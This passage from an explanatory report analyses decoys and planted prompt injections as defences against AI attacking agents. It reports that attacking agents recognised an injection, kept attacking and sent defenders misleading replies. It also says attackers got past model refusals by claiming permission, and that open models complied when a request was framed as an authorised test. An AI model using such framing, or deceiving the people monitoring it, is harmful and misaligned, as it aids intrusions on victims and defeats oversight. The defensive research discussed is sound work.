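Whether the disguise deters anyone also depends on how much the attacker loses by entering a decoy. Suppose 95% of the machines with a certain sign are decoys. The attacker then enters 19 decoys for each real machine. At $0.50 each, the decoys cost $9.50, so the attack is worthwhile only if a real machine is worth more than that. The second check reduces this cost to about $0.80. These prices come from one small test and leave out the cost of attacking the real machine, but few servers worth protecting are worth less than $10 to a criminal. The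 expense of running the model will therefore seldom deter attackers, but the risk of detection might, especially if they could lose access to the whole network by touching a decoy.

Some evidence suggests that doubt alone changes behaviour. *Rouxii* cites a study of 130 professional security testers in which those who had been told there might be decoys made less progress, even when they couldn't identify them. In the Rouxii tests, the researchers asked the agent for its next step before and after telling it that decoys were present. When it had planned to attack a target, real or fake, it switched to avoiding it 40% of the time if it had the clues and 23% of the time if it didn't. Tracebit's fake security report had a much larger effect on the agents that read it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also hide real systems behind misleading details, but they aim to conceal the system or its weaknesses,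 not to make it look like a trap.

None of these tests measured what happens once attackers expect the disguise. Attackers would probably stop trusting the signs that defenders can copy. Decoys with those signs would then start to catch attackers again, so the defender would gain something whether or not attackers trusted the signs. An attacker who wants one particular company's data would be the hardest to deter, since that attacker can't move on to an easier target.

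### Training that protects both sides

Training a model to resist prompt injection protects a customer's assistant, but it also protects an attacking agent built on the same model. If a planted instruction no longer works on the assistant, it probably won't stop the attacking agent either.

A failed prompt injection can also expose the decoy. In the tests by Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, the agents that recognised the published injection kept attacking but told their operators about it. One recommended in its report that the operator treat the server as a trap for other agents. The injection was an instruction to send the name of the agent's model to a certain address. Over 30 runs, the agents sent something there 27 times but never the name of their own model, so a defender who counted only the replies would have thought the injection was working.

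Leaving models easy to hijack for the defenders' benefit would do more harm than good, because criminals could use the same weakness against every company that has an AI assistant, while defenders could use it only against intruders who happened to read the planted text. Making models harder to hijack would also mainly weaken defences that rely on planted instructions. The protections against injection that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested did not reduce the effect of false information.

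Some training could help legitimate agents without helping attackers. The legitimate agent in *Optional Traps* lost its access because it used a key it had found instead of the correct one in its instructions. Developers could prevent this kind of false alarm by training agents to use only the credentials their operator gave them. An intruder with no key of its own couldn't get in if it followed that rule. Some legitimate agents can also restrict themselves more than an attacker can. An assistant that summarises emails doesn't need to run commands while it reads them, but an attacking agent has to act on what the victim's servers send back.

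Model providers can also restrict who uses their models for attacks, which would make misleading the agent less important. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues left most leading commercial models out of their tests because the models refused the tasks, and could include Claude Opus 5 only through a special access programme for security work. But such controls are far from complete. The attackers whose records Biasini examined often got help just by saying they had permission. The open models in the Rouxii tests, which refuse bare requests to attack something, also complied when the prompt described an authorised test.

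Access controls don't apply to models that attackers can download and run themselves. The other software they need may also be free. Roh and colleagues cite an October 2026 report from Microsoft on a state-backed campaign that used ARTEX, whose code is public. Planted instructions may not stop open-weight models either. Four of the five models that recognised the published injection were GLM and DeepSeek models, whose developers have released the weights of many of their models. Switching to such a model would not have made an attacker more vulnerable to that injection.
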